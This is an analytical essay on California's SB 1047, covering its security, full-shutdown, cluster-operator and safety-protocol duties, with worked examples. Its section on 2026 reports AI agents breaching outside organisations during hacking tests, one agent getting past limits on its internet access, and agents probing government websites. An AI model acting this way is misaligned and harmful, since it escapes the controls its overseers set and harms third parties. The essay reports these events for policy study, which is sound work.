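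By then a successful thief stood to gain much more than in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Better models also help people break into the companies that make them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reported that the time from discovering a flaw to confirming a way to exploit it had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours.

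Developers have raised their stated aims. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that the policy's 2026 version required protection against insiders and named SL4 in its recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among its highest priorities. These are goals, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* said the roadmap showed how far the company still had to go.

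### Could the law demand protection against states?

The cybersecurity duty seems to have drawn few objections of its own. Opponents' main arguments about the period before training concerned the exemption and the thresholds, and companies already had a commercial reason to guard their weights. Weight security later became a standard part of their own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares policies from twelve companies, lists it among the common elements.

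*A major flaw in SP1047 re APTs and sophisticated threat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the reference to advanced persistent threats the biggest flaw in the bill. It argued that no organisation can keep out a patient and determined adversary, because all software has flaws and people make mistakes. Yet the bill, it said, would hold the AI company responsible even when the attackers came in through a supplier. The post argued that the auditor the bill required would be an ideal way in, since employees would readily open an attachment from their own auditor. It also objected that the firms that sold the failed security products would escape blame through their licence terms, and it called for the federal government to regulate software vendors first.

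A commenter replied that the bill punished inadequate protection, not being hacked. A company with appropriate protections would have complied even if a foreign intelligence service got through them. This is the better reading. The enrolled bill contains the word "reasonable". The post quoted a version without it, but even that version required only protections "appropriate in light of the risks". The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech likewise read the final text as requiring protections reasonably designed to prevent the listed harms.

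The author answered that after a breach, investigators would almost certainly blame the company anyway. That worry is harder to dismiss, because once somebody has stolen a dangerous model, it is easy to find a precaution that would have stopped the theft and call its absence unreasonable. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the higher levels ranged from thinking SL3 was enough against anyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Both sides in a lawsuit could therefore have found a respectable specialist to support them.

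Still, "state attackers" covers a wide range. RAND thought SL5 was impossible in 2024 and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which has been building prototypes to turn that level into a standard companies could adopt. A court could hardly have called a company unreasonable for lacking protections that did not exist. SL4 covers the standard operations of state hacking groups, which the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 times a year. Its measures were expensive and inconvenient, but a company could have started on many of them.

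Because SB 1047 named advanced persistent threats, a developer could not have left them out of its planning altogether. Anthropic excluded them from ASL-3 because testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to the harm such attackers could already do. Under SB 1047, that would have been a reasonable argument about what was appropriate to the risk, but the company would have had to make it for each covered model, and it weakens as models improve. By 2026, a model that could find thousands of unknown software flaws might have been useful even to a capable intelligence service.

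*AI companies aren't planning to secure* says that SL5 would slow development and put any company that adopted it alone at a disadvantage, so strong security requires coordination. This is an argument for a legal duty, since a law that binds all the large developers is one form of coordination. Such a law works less well if nobody can tell how secure a competitor is, and the essay notes that companies cannot easily prove their own level. The independent audits that the bill required from 2026 might have helped with this.

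### Vague or flexible

Leaving particular controls out of the bill was sensible. A list written in 2024 would have become outdated as attackers improved, and RAND warned that detailed rules can draw attention away from an organisation's actual weaknesses. RAND also warned that a very flexible framework can leave a company insecure even if it follows every instruction.

The weaker part of the wording was the test of how much security was enough. The appropriate level depended on the risks of a model that did not yet exist, so this duty still required some of the forecasting that legislators had removed with the exemption. A wrong forecast had milder consequences here, since a developer could strengthen its protections during the run, and one in doubt could take extra precautions, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. But some protections take years to build, and a company that underestimated its model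 could not have caught up within a run lasting months.

The bill also did not specify which attackers a developer had to withstand at a given level of risk. Two companies with similar models could have aimed for SL3 and SL4, each believing it had complied. RAND's approach would have avoided this because it specifies the attacker and lets the controls change. The Government Operations Agency could have adopted something similar in its guidance, but the guidance would have been voluntary.

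## The full shutdown capability

The second of the eight duties in section 22603(a) required a developer, before it began training, to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". This duty addressed trouble caused by the model itself, which cybersecurity does little against because it protects the model from outsiders.

### What had to stop

The California Legislature's enrolled bill defined a full shutdown as an end to the operation of all of the following:

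- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

An unmodified copy of a model counted as a derivative, so the last item included most of the copies a company runs, such as those that serve customers and those its engineers use before release.

The developer did not have to delete anything and could restart later from the stored weights, which makes stopping a training run fairly cheap. If the $139 million run from the earlier example lasts 90 days, it uses about 32,000 chips and costs about $64,000 an hour. If the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop wastes at most an hour's work. Each idle day after that costs about $1.5 million, or less if the company uses the chips for something else. Stopping a released model costs more, because customers may have built products on it.

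The drafting mistake in the definition of a derivative also left an odd gap in the definition of "full" shutdown. Read literally, the derivative definition left out most fine-tuned versions, so the shutdown capability might not have had to cover the copies that most people used. A court would probably have avoided this result.

### Having the capability and using it

The bill required developers to be able to fully shut a model down, but let them decide when they would have to do it. Each developer had to describe those conditions in detail in its safety and security protocol and make sure that its staff followed the protocol. A developer that had committed to shutting a model down if, for example, it began acting on computers outside its test environment would therefore have broken the law by failing to do so. Earlier drafts also let a court order a full shutdown.

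Since each company wrote its own conditions, a cautious lawyer might have advised making them narrow. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance, so "when management considers it necessary" would probably not have been enough. But a company could have set a precise condition that was very unlikely to be met.

Unlike the June draft, the enrolled bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

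Suppose an electricity company uses a covered model to help balance its network. If the developer shuts the model down for every customer at once, it may cause a blackout while trying to prevent some other disaster. The bill required the developer to consider this risk but did not forbid the shutdown. It mentioned the risk from shutting down "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that a developer could have treated copies differently, perhaps by leaving the electricity company's copy running until its engineers had switched to something else. The bill did not specify how long such a delay could last before the shutdown was no longer prompt.

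The sentence applied at the moment of shutdown, but a developer could hardly have complied without already knowing which customers ran critical systems and what those customers would use instead.

### Three versions of the definition

Most of the argument was about whose copies of a model a developer had to be able to shut down. Legislators answered this question in three ways between June and August 2024.

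Under the 5 June version of the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer and storage device in the "custody, control, or possession" of the original developer or of anyone who operated a computing cluster. This included machines that someone else provided remotely under an agreement, so a developer could not escape the duty by renting computers. Read literally, the reference to cluster operators also covered a copy that a stranger ran on a rented cluster, even if the developer had no access to that cluster.

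However, the definition excluded a model to which someone had gained access under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. The wording is hard to follow, but it seems to describe a standard open-source licence, which anyone can accept without asking. A copy downloaded under such a licence fell outside the definition, while a copy supplied to a bank under a negotiated contract stayed inside it. The status of the developer's own copies after it published the model was less clear. Because the exclusion applied to "a covered model", not to particular copies, a developer could have argued that publication exempted the entire model from the duty, including the copies on its own servers.

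The analysis for the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June called the requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The committee's rewrite dropped the custody test and the licence exclusion. A full shutdown now meant ending the operation of "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The committee explained that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model rather than into the model itself. It said people who downloaded open models could "rest easy" because their copies would contain no permanent kill switch.

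The rewrite was simpler but had two flaws. "Any of" could mean that stopping just one of the three was enough, which would not be a full shutdown. The condition about control applied only to derivatives, so it did not limit "a covered model".

The enrolled text corrected both by changing "any" to "all" and requiring that the covered model, like its derivatives, be "controlled by a developer". It did not restore the June print's mention of machines provided remotely by agreement. A developer plainly controls a copy on servers that it rents and manages. But "controlled" is less clear than the June wording when a cloud company sells access to the model under its own name and on its own machines.

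### The open-weight objection

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded. A duty to be able to stop every copy would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from a group whose members include IBM and Meta, made this argument against an early draft. It said that lawmakers needed to understand how a shutdown could work for open models before passing such a provision, and that the bill contained no explanation. It asked lawmakers to limit developers' obligations to cases where developers had control.

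The privacy committee quoted a similar complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce about the 5 June print. The Chamber said the bill impeded open release because developers had to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for later uses they could not control. It thought the licence exclusion was unnecessarily hard to interpret and, in any case, insufficient. That was a fair description, and the committee removed the exclusion.

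On 1 July, Wiener (2024) wrote to the start-up investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that the phrase "kill switch" was "evocative but misleading". He said he had never intended the duty to cover models outside a developer's control, and that the recent amendments had made this "crystal clear". A month later, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied that the text did not match his description, because it limited the duty to models under the developer's control only for derivatives, not for covered models.

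Andreessen Horowitz had read the words correctly. The words also allowed a narrower reading, in which "a covered model" meant only the developer's original, because every copy was also a derivative and the condition about control applied to derivatives. But a company deciding whether to publish a model that had cost more than $100 million would not want to depend on a court accepting that reading.

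Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reached much the same view about a claim by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, that the kill switch would destroy open-source AI. It listed the claim as a possible misrepresentation but judged it ambiguous, because the June wording could have caused real confusion. It also said that the versions before the 20 June amendment had unambiguously required the developer to have control. That isn't quite true of the 5 June print, which included machines belonging to cluster operators.

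The August amendments ended the argument about the wording. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the duty did not cover copies of published weights held by other people. Some open-source organisations had already turned to other matters. On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), who build or host open software and models, sent Wiener a detailed list of concerns about vague definitions, certification and the computing thresholds that did not include the shutdown duty. When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, it still complained of "kill switches and full shutdown mandates". But its argument about open models now rested on liability, because the original developer might be held liable if a stranger trained a published model on weapons data.

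That argument was stronger, though it concerned the duty to take reasonable care before release. Brookings noted that determined people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that publishing a dangerous model was careless, whatever safeguards it came with. Brookings added that ordinary negligence law might already have the same result.

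The amendment that satisfied open-source developers also left a gap in the protection. If a company finds a serious danger in a model that it runs on its own servers, it can withdraw the model the same day. If it has published the weights, it can withdraw only its own copies, and the people most likely to misuse the model will keep theirs. Better drafting could not have fixed this, because users could remove a shutdown control built into a published model. A developer who intends to publish therefore needs to be surer of its tests than one who does not. Critics said the bill favoured closed models, and in this respect it did, but the difference arises because nobody can recall published weights.

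The same limit applied to stolen copies and to copies that a model had sent to outside machines, because the developer no longer controlled them. The shutdown duty could help only if the developer acted before the weights left its systems, so it depended heavily on the security duty.

### What a prompt shutdown takes

The section-by-section summary points out that the bill let developers choose how to shut a model down. In practice, a company that trains and sells a large model would need to do at least five things.

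1. List the copies. The company needs a current record of every checkpoint and every running copy, including those in partners' data centres and in employees' experiments. If a copy is missing from the record, it will go on running after everyone believes the shutdown is complete. The record is much easier to keep from the first checkpoint onwards than to reconstruct later.
2. Settle who can give the order. Trouble may start at three in the morning, and the engineer who notices it may be reluctant to halt a run costing $64,000 an hour without approval. The bill required senior staff to answer for compliance with the protocol, but it did not say who could order a shutdown.
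3. Halt the training jobs. Software called a scheduler assigns work to the chips and usually restarts any job that fails, because hardware faults are common in large runs. Staff therefore have to cancel the job in the scheduler and block new ones. If they merely stop the program, the scheduler may start it again.
4. Cut off access in both directions. Customers and employees must no longer be able to send the model requests. If the model was working as an agent, using other software to carry out tasks, the company must also cancel the passwords and permissions it was using and look for programs it has started. Those programs can keep running on other machines after the model has stopped.
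5. Bring in the cloud hosts. Where another company owns the machines, the developer may need its help to confirm that everything has stopped, or to cut the power or network connection if the developer's own controls fail. A contract should settle this in advance, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night.

None of this requires new science, but most of it takes preparation, which is the argument for imposing the duty before training. A company can also rehearse the shutdown procedure on a small model, at little cost, before it has a dangerous one to shut down.

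The bill did not define "promptly", and the time available varies widely with the danger. A developer that learns of a weakness in its safeguards may have hours or days. If someone is copying the weights out over a fast connection, a shutdown that takes an hour is useless. A developer could have set a different deadline for each condition in its protocol.

One of Andreessen Horowitz's two practical objections to the duty was that developers cannot know before training whether a model will be covered, so all of them would have to install a kill switch. This was mostly wrong, because only developers planning training runs close to the thresholds would have been unsure.

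Its other objection was that hackers could use a kill switch as easily as regulators could, much like a backdoor in encryption. A single command that stops every copy of a widely used model would appeal to a saboteur or an angry employee. But the comparison with encryption is weak, because an encryption backdoor lets an intruder read secrets, whereas a malicious shutdown causes an interruption from which the company can recover. Companies that run models on their own servers can also already switch those servers off. The main difficulty is that the usual protection against misuse, requiring two people to approve the command, also makes the shutdown slower.

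### The parallel duty on cluster operators

Section 22604 of the enrolled bill put a second shutdown duty on the companies that own the machines. It applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", defined as a set of machines that:

- had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second;
- had a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second;
- could be used to train AI.

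The size makes sense beside the threshold for a covered model:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. At 40% of it, a plausible rate for a large training run, the same job takes about 29 days. A cluster half the size could finish in about 58 days, and its operator would have had no duties under this section. The definition also did not specify the arithmetic's precision. Chips perform more operations per second on less precise numbers, so a cluster might have met the threshold at one precision and missed it at another.

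The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The operator then needed written policies and procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information and repeat the assessment before each later use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer reached the cluster, with dates and times;
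- keep records of its compliance for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request;
- have the capability to promptly shut down any resources "being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

A developer with its own data centre had no outside operator to do any of this, and only the duties in section 22603 applied to it. For a developer that rented its machines, the operator provided a second way to stop a model if the developer could not or would not stop it. The operator's duty was also broader than the developer's in one respect, because it referred to "models", not only covered models. A customer running a downloaded open model on a large enough scale could have lost access to its rented machines, even though the original developer could not shut down that copy. But this would have done little to recall published weights, because most people who download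 a model run it on far less hardware than it took to train, and their hosts would have had no duty to be able to stop them.

The bill did not say when an operator should use the shutdown capability. Developers had to write down their conditions for a shutdown, but operators did not, and section 22604 did not require operators to act at a developer's request. An earlier draft had tied the capability to "the event of an emergency", but the privacy committee deleted those words. The penalties were modest for companies of this size, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

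The California Chamber of Commerce criticized these provisions in its request for a veto. It said they would force cloud companies to collect personal data and guess their customers' intentions, and that customers would move to providers outside the United States. Its letter quoted the bill as requiring operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, and referred to a shutdown in an emergency, but both expressions came from the earlier draft. Under the enrolled text, operators had to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. That is easier to judge, because few customers rent tens of thousands of connected chips for weeks, and there are few reasons to do so.

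The privacy complaint was weak for the same reason. Very few individuals buy computing on this scale, and the bill let operators ask a corporate customer for the company's contact details instead of those of a named person. The worry about losing foreign customers is harder to dismiss. A company spending $100 million on a training run might well prefer a host that isn't legally required to be able to interrupt it, although any host can already cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

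### Stopping models in 2026

Nobody knew in 2024 how a leading developer would behave when it had a reason to stop. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work after their models reached computer systems outside the companies' control.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. It later paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported the pause on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement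 learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as far back as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

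OpenAI's next stop was quicker and wider. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run. It also reports that by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to a different set of incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

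The companies announced all of these pauses as their own decisions. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can interrupt and restart expensive training, which makes SB 1047's duty look less burdensome than its opponents claimed. They are weaker evidence that either company could have carried out a full shutdown, because each covered only some models or some kinds of work.

They also show a limit of the duty. In July, the attack had been over for a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and being able to stop every copy within a minute would not have helped during that week. SB 1047 required monitoring only indirectly, through the protocol and the general duty of reasonable care.

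The bill would have had more effect on what happened after the companies knew. Both companies would have had to write down their conditions for a full shutdown before training these models, and the Attorney General could have compared their response with those conditions. SB 53, the law in force by then, has no shutdown duty. According to a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois, alarmed by models "going rogue", asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of their work, with outside parties to verify it.

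## The written safety and security protocol

The third duty in section 22603(a) was to "implement a written and separate safety and security protocol". Because the bill let developers choose their own tests and safeguards, much of what they did about dangerous abilities would have depended on this document.

The definition in the California Legislature's enrolled text required the developer to use the protocol to manage risks across a model's whole life. The protocol also had to make compliance a condition of training the model, operating it, possessing it, or giving outsiders access to it. A company that had stopped running a model but kept its weights on a disk would still have been bound. The bill did not explain "separate". It presumably meant a document that stood alone, so that a company could not scatter its commitments across internal manuals. It probably did not mean a new document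 for every model, since the definition refers to "covered models" in the plural.

### The nine required contents

| Subject | Item in 22603(a)(3) | What the developer had to write down |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | (A) | Protections and procedures that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Requirements that others can check | (B) | Objective requirements, detailed enough for the developer or a third party to tell readily whether staff had followed them |
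| | (F), (G) | How it would meet its obligations under the whole act, and how it would put this section's safeguards in place |
| Testing | (C) | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether the model or its derivatives pose an unreasonable risk |
| Later modification | (D) | How the tests assess the risks of post-training modifications |
| | (E) | How the tests deal with the possibility that someone uses the model to modify a model, or create another covered model, in a dangerous way |
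| Shutdown | (H) | The conditions for a full shutdown |
| Changes to the protocol | (I) | The procedure for modifying it |

Item (A) refers to the developer's "duty" to avoid producing a dangerous model as though another provision imposed that duty, but none does so in those words. The closest is the catch-all in paragraph (8), although the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that ordinary negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care.

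Item (B) would have ruled out many vague corporate commitments. "We test rigorously for biological risks" would fail, because nobody can tell whether the company has done it. "The biosecurity team tests each saved checkpoint within five days, and the head of safety signs the result" would pass, because an outsider can ask to see the signature. But (B) would only have helped to check whether a developer followed its own protocol. A protocol with very low standards could easily have satisfied it, and the only protection against that was the requirement of reasonable care in (A) and (C).

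The testing procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate". A developer that kept the weights on its own servers could reasonably count a model's refusal of dangerous requests as making it safer. A developer that planned to publish the weights could not, because anyone who downloaded them could cheaply remove the refusals.

Items (D) and (E) required the developer to consider what others might later do with the model. The 5 June print of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection marked up, also required the tests to include modifications by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities, and to leave a reasonable margin for safety. The committee's amendments removed both requirements. That was a loss, since a company's own staff have less reason to find a problem that would delay their product. Item (E), which survived, covers, for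 instance, a model that is harmless in itself but can write training material that makes a second model dangerous.

The bill did not limit how a developer could change its protocol. A company could have written under (I) that a single executive may rewrite any test, and then weakened one in the middle of a run. It would have had to keep a dated record of the change and, if the change was material, publish an updated copy of the protocol within 30 days. It could therefore have released the model before telling the public about the change. The June version of the bill had required an updated copy within ten business days of any change, but the copy would have gone only to a state office.

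The Frontier Model Division could also have added criteria for protocols through its guidance. The committee deleted this power, so developers could be sure that the list would stay at nine items unless the legislature changed it.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

Until August 2024, the bill required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that developers cannot foresee every harm because models can behave in unexpected ways, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing liability law. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* described the change as relaxing the language.

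The change from assurance to care relaxed the duty, because it made developers answerable for how they behaved rather than for how the model turned out. If a company had tested thoroughly, consulted outside experts, and still missed a dangerous ability that nobody in the field had thought to look for, the Attorney General could have argued under the June wording that the protocol never provided assurance, since the company followed it and produced a dangerous model anyway. Under the final wording, the company would have had a good defence. The difference was smaller than it sounds, though, because the June text already said that assurance did not mean practical certainty.

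The amendments also told courts what to look at when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed it;
- whether it was worse than, comparable to or better than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigour of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risks.

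This moved partway towards a proposal Anthropic had made in July. The Los Angeles Times (2024) summarised that proposal as holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes, rather than enforcing the law before any harm occurred.

If one company published a strong protocol, its rivals would have looked careless by comparison, and the standard might have risen over time. But each company could have defended a weak protocol by pointing to the others if theirs were weak too. The comparison was not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless, though a judge would have needed considerable confidence in the expert witnesses to do so.

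One important rule, section 22603(c), did not change to a standard of care. It forbade a developer to release a model "if there is an unreasonable risk", however careful the developer had been. The company in the example might therefore have complied with every duty before training and still have broken the law by releasing its model. A court might have avoided this by judging the risk on what the developer could have known at the time. The summary defines an unreasonable risk as "a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which does not settle whether that is the right test.

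### A worked example: biological weapons

Suppose a company plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $278 million at the prices used earlier. It will sell access to the model and keep the weights private. Among other things, its protocol has to address the risk that the model helps someone make a biological weapon.

The company would do well to start from the definition of critical harm, because it determines what the tests should measure. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere does not count, so the tests have to show whether people get further with the model than without it, not just whether the model knows dangerous facts. A harm can still count if the model draws on public sources. Calvin gave the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers with expert skill so that someone can assemble and release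 a weapon. That would be a critical harm because an ordinary person could not have combined them.

The company might then divide the work as follows.

| Part of the protocol | What the company could write before the run | What it could learn only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (A) | A limit on acceptable help: biologists who use the model must not do better on set tasks than those with a search engine, beyond a stated margin | Whether the model stays within the limit |
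| Checkable requirements (B), (F), (G) | Who runs each test and by when, who signs the result, and who may use the model in the meantime | The results to be signed |
| Testing (C) | Written questions halfway through the run and at the end, then a trial with volunteers if the score passes a set level | The scores, and whether the questions are hard enough to be informative |
| Modification by others (D) | A second round of tests on a copy without refusals, and a third on a copy with research software attached | How far each change raises the scores |
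| Use in making other models (E) | A test of whether the model's output can make a second model better at the same tasks | Whether it can |
| Shutdown (H) | A rule to stop every copy if the model passes the limit while anyone outside the test team has access | Whether the condition is ever met |
| Changes (I) | Who may replace a test, with written reasons, and a ban on loosening the limit during a run | Which tests need replacing |

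The right-hand column also includes the choice of safeguards. Before training, the company can promise to add filters that block dangerous conversations, but it can't know how strict they need to be until it has seen what the model can do.

The trial with volunteers shows why it is worth settling even dull details early. Suppose that 20% of the biologists with a search engine complete a harmless stand-in task, and that the company would be alarmed if 40% of those with the model did. With 30 people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move it, is

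√(0.2 × 0.8 / 30 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.115

The gap of 0.20 is then only about 1.7 standard errors, while the usual test of statistical significance requires 1.96. A trial of this size would miss a real doubling more than half the time, whereas one with 80 people in each group would detect it about four times in five. If a company chose the size after seeing worrying early scores, it would be tempted to run the small trial and announce that it had found no significant effect. If its protocol already specified 80 people in each group, it could not do this without leaving a record.

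The enrolled bill did not require this much detail before the training run. The company could have described its procedure in more general terms and recorded the specific tests later, before release.

### Can anyone write tests for a model that does not exist?

The Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument was about the exemption for models judged harmless in advance, and it became much weaker when legislators deleted that exemption. A narrower objection remained, because developers still had to write down, before training, how they would test a model whose abilities they could not foresee.

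The committee's June text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results that would be sufficient" to show that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk, in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure. This was a serious problem because a new model might answer every question in a test written for its predecessor, and the test would then show only that the new model was better. The model might also gain an ability that nobody had written a test for. A developer that took the requirement literally would have had to guess which tests would be sufficient, and then defend that guess under penalty of perjury, which still applied to the annual certificate of compliance.

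After the August amendments, supporters could reasonably reply that the protocol fixed a procedure rather than a result. Medical researchers similarly register how they will measure a drug's effect before they give it to anyone, because they don't yet know whether it works.

The reply shows that developers could have complied, but not that their tests would have been adequate. The medical comparison is less helpful on this point, because someone testing a drug for high blood pressure knows to measure blood pressure, while an AI developer may not know which abilities to look for. The bill let the developer revise its procedure as it learned more, and relied on the general duty of reasonable care to cover anything the procedure had missed.

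This flexibility had a drawback that supporters tended to overlook. The enrolled text no longer made developers say in advance which results would count as safe, as the June text had. A company that has spent $278 million on a model and sees a borderline score a week before launch has a strong incentive to decide that the score is acceptable. Item (B) required objective compliance requirements, but developers did not have to include a pass mark among them. The shutdown conditions had to be detailed, but they might have applied only to emergencies. Legislators could have asked developers to set provisional pass marks and to publish their reasons whenever they changed one. That would have met the objection about unknown abilities without leaving developers free to choose the standard after seeing the score.

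### Following, keeping and publishing the protocol

Paragraphs (4) to (8) of section 22603(a) governed what happened to the protocol once the developer had written it.

Paragraph (4) required the developer to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol "as written". This made the company's own promises legally binding, including any that went beyond what the bill required. It also gave companies a reason to promise little, because a more ambitious protocol could be broken in more ways. The main pressure to promise more came from comparison with other developers' protocols. The developer also had to designate senior people to take responsibility for compliance by employees and contractors, monitor it and report on it. The bill did not specify their rank or who should receive their reports.

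Paragraph (5) required the developer to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use and for five years after that. This period made sense for a product that the company sold and later withdrew, but it is hard to say when it began or ended for a model that the company never released. An investigator might still need the protocol if someone had stolen such a model.

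Paragraph (6) required a yearly review of the protocol to account for changes in the model's capabilities and in industry best practice. A three-month training run would usually end before the first review, so during the run the developer would have depended on its own procedure for changing the protocol. Although the sponsors read the duties as applying before and during training, the yearly reviews and record-keeping would have continued long after training ended.

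Paragraph (7) required the developer to "conspicuously" publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send the same copy to the Attorney General. The developer could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law made confidential. The Attorney General could request the full text, which was exempt from California's public records law. Earlier versions of the bill required the developer to send the full protocol to the Frontier Model Division, but did not require it to publish anything. Calvin explained that public release replaced this arrangement when legislators abolished the division, and that auditors would help check whether companies redacted too much.

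This duty also applied before training, so outsiders could have read a developer's plans while there was still time to object. They might not have learned that a particular run was about to start, since one protocol could have covered several models. The exception for public safety was likely to matter most for biological weapons, because a full set of test questions might help an attacker. A company can still publish who runs a test and what score triggers a delay.

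Finally, paragraph (8) required reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, so a developer could not treat its own protocol as a complete list of its responsibilities. Suppose another laboratory reported a new way to bring out dangerous knowledge in similar models while the developer was halfway through a training run. Even if the protocol did not mention the technique and staff had followed it perfectly, the developer would still have had to take reasonable care to address the risk.

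### The voluntary frameworks of 2024

Leading developers already had documents of this kind. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first put it into practice that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. That first policy was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four categories of risk. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

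All three follow a pattern that the UK government also described in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The table compares all three with the protocol in the enrolled bill. In the table, "effective computing" means computing adjusted for improvements in training methods.

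| | When the developer tests | When it must stop training | Who can change the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 protocol | As its own procedure provides, and before release | When its own shutdown conditions are met | The developer, with dated records and publication |
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | After every fourfold increase in effective computing, and every three months | When a model needs safeguards that are not ready | Anthropic, with its board's approval |
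| OpenAI's framework (2023) | After every twofold increase in effective computing | When a model is still rated critical after safeguards | OpenAI |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | When safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's own threshold | Each company, for its own framework |

After the June amendments, SB 1047 had no general rule against continuing to train a dangerous model. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such a rule, so on paper their voluntary documents were stricter than the bill on this point. The Assembly committee could fairly say that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that "these developers already claim to implement".

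In an August 2024 letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some companies had no safety and security protocol or were vague about it, and that nothing protected the public from misleading claims. The bill required companies to adopt a protocol whose details they could choose, and to be honest about it. Amodei thought this was a major improvement "with very little downside". Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quoted the letter at length.

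A company can easily revise a voluntary document, as OpenAI has done with its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels to two, High and Critical, and moved the risk of mass persuasion out of the framework. The framework still covers training, since a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development as well as before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, however, an internal advisory group only recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. In August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

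Some of these changes may well have been improvements, and SB 1047 would have allowed most of them. But under the bill, a court could have asked whether the new version still amounted to reasonable care. SB 53 later required large developers to publish frameworks, and OpenAI (2026) kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the one it wrote for that law.

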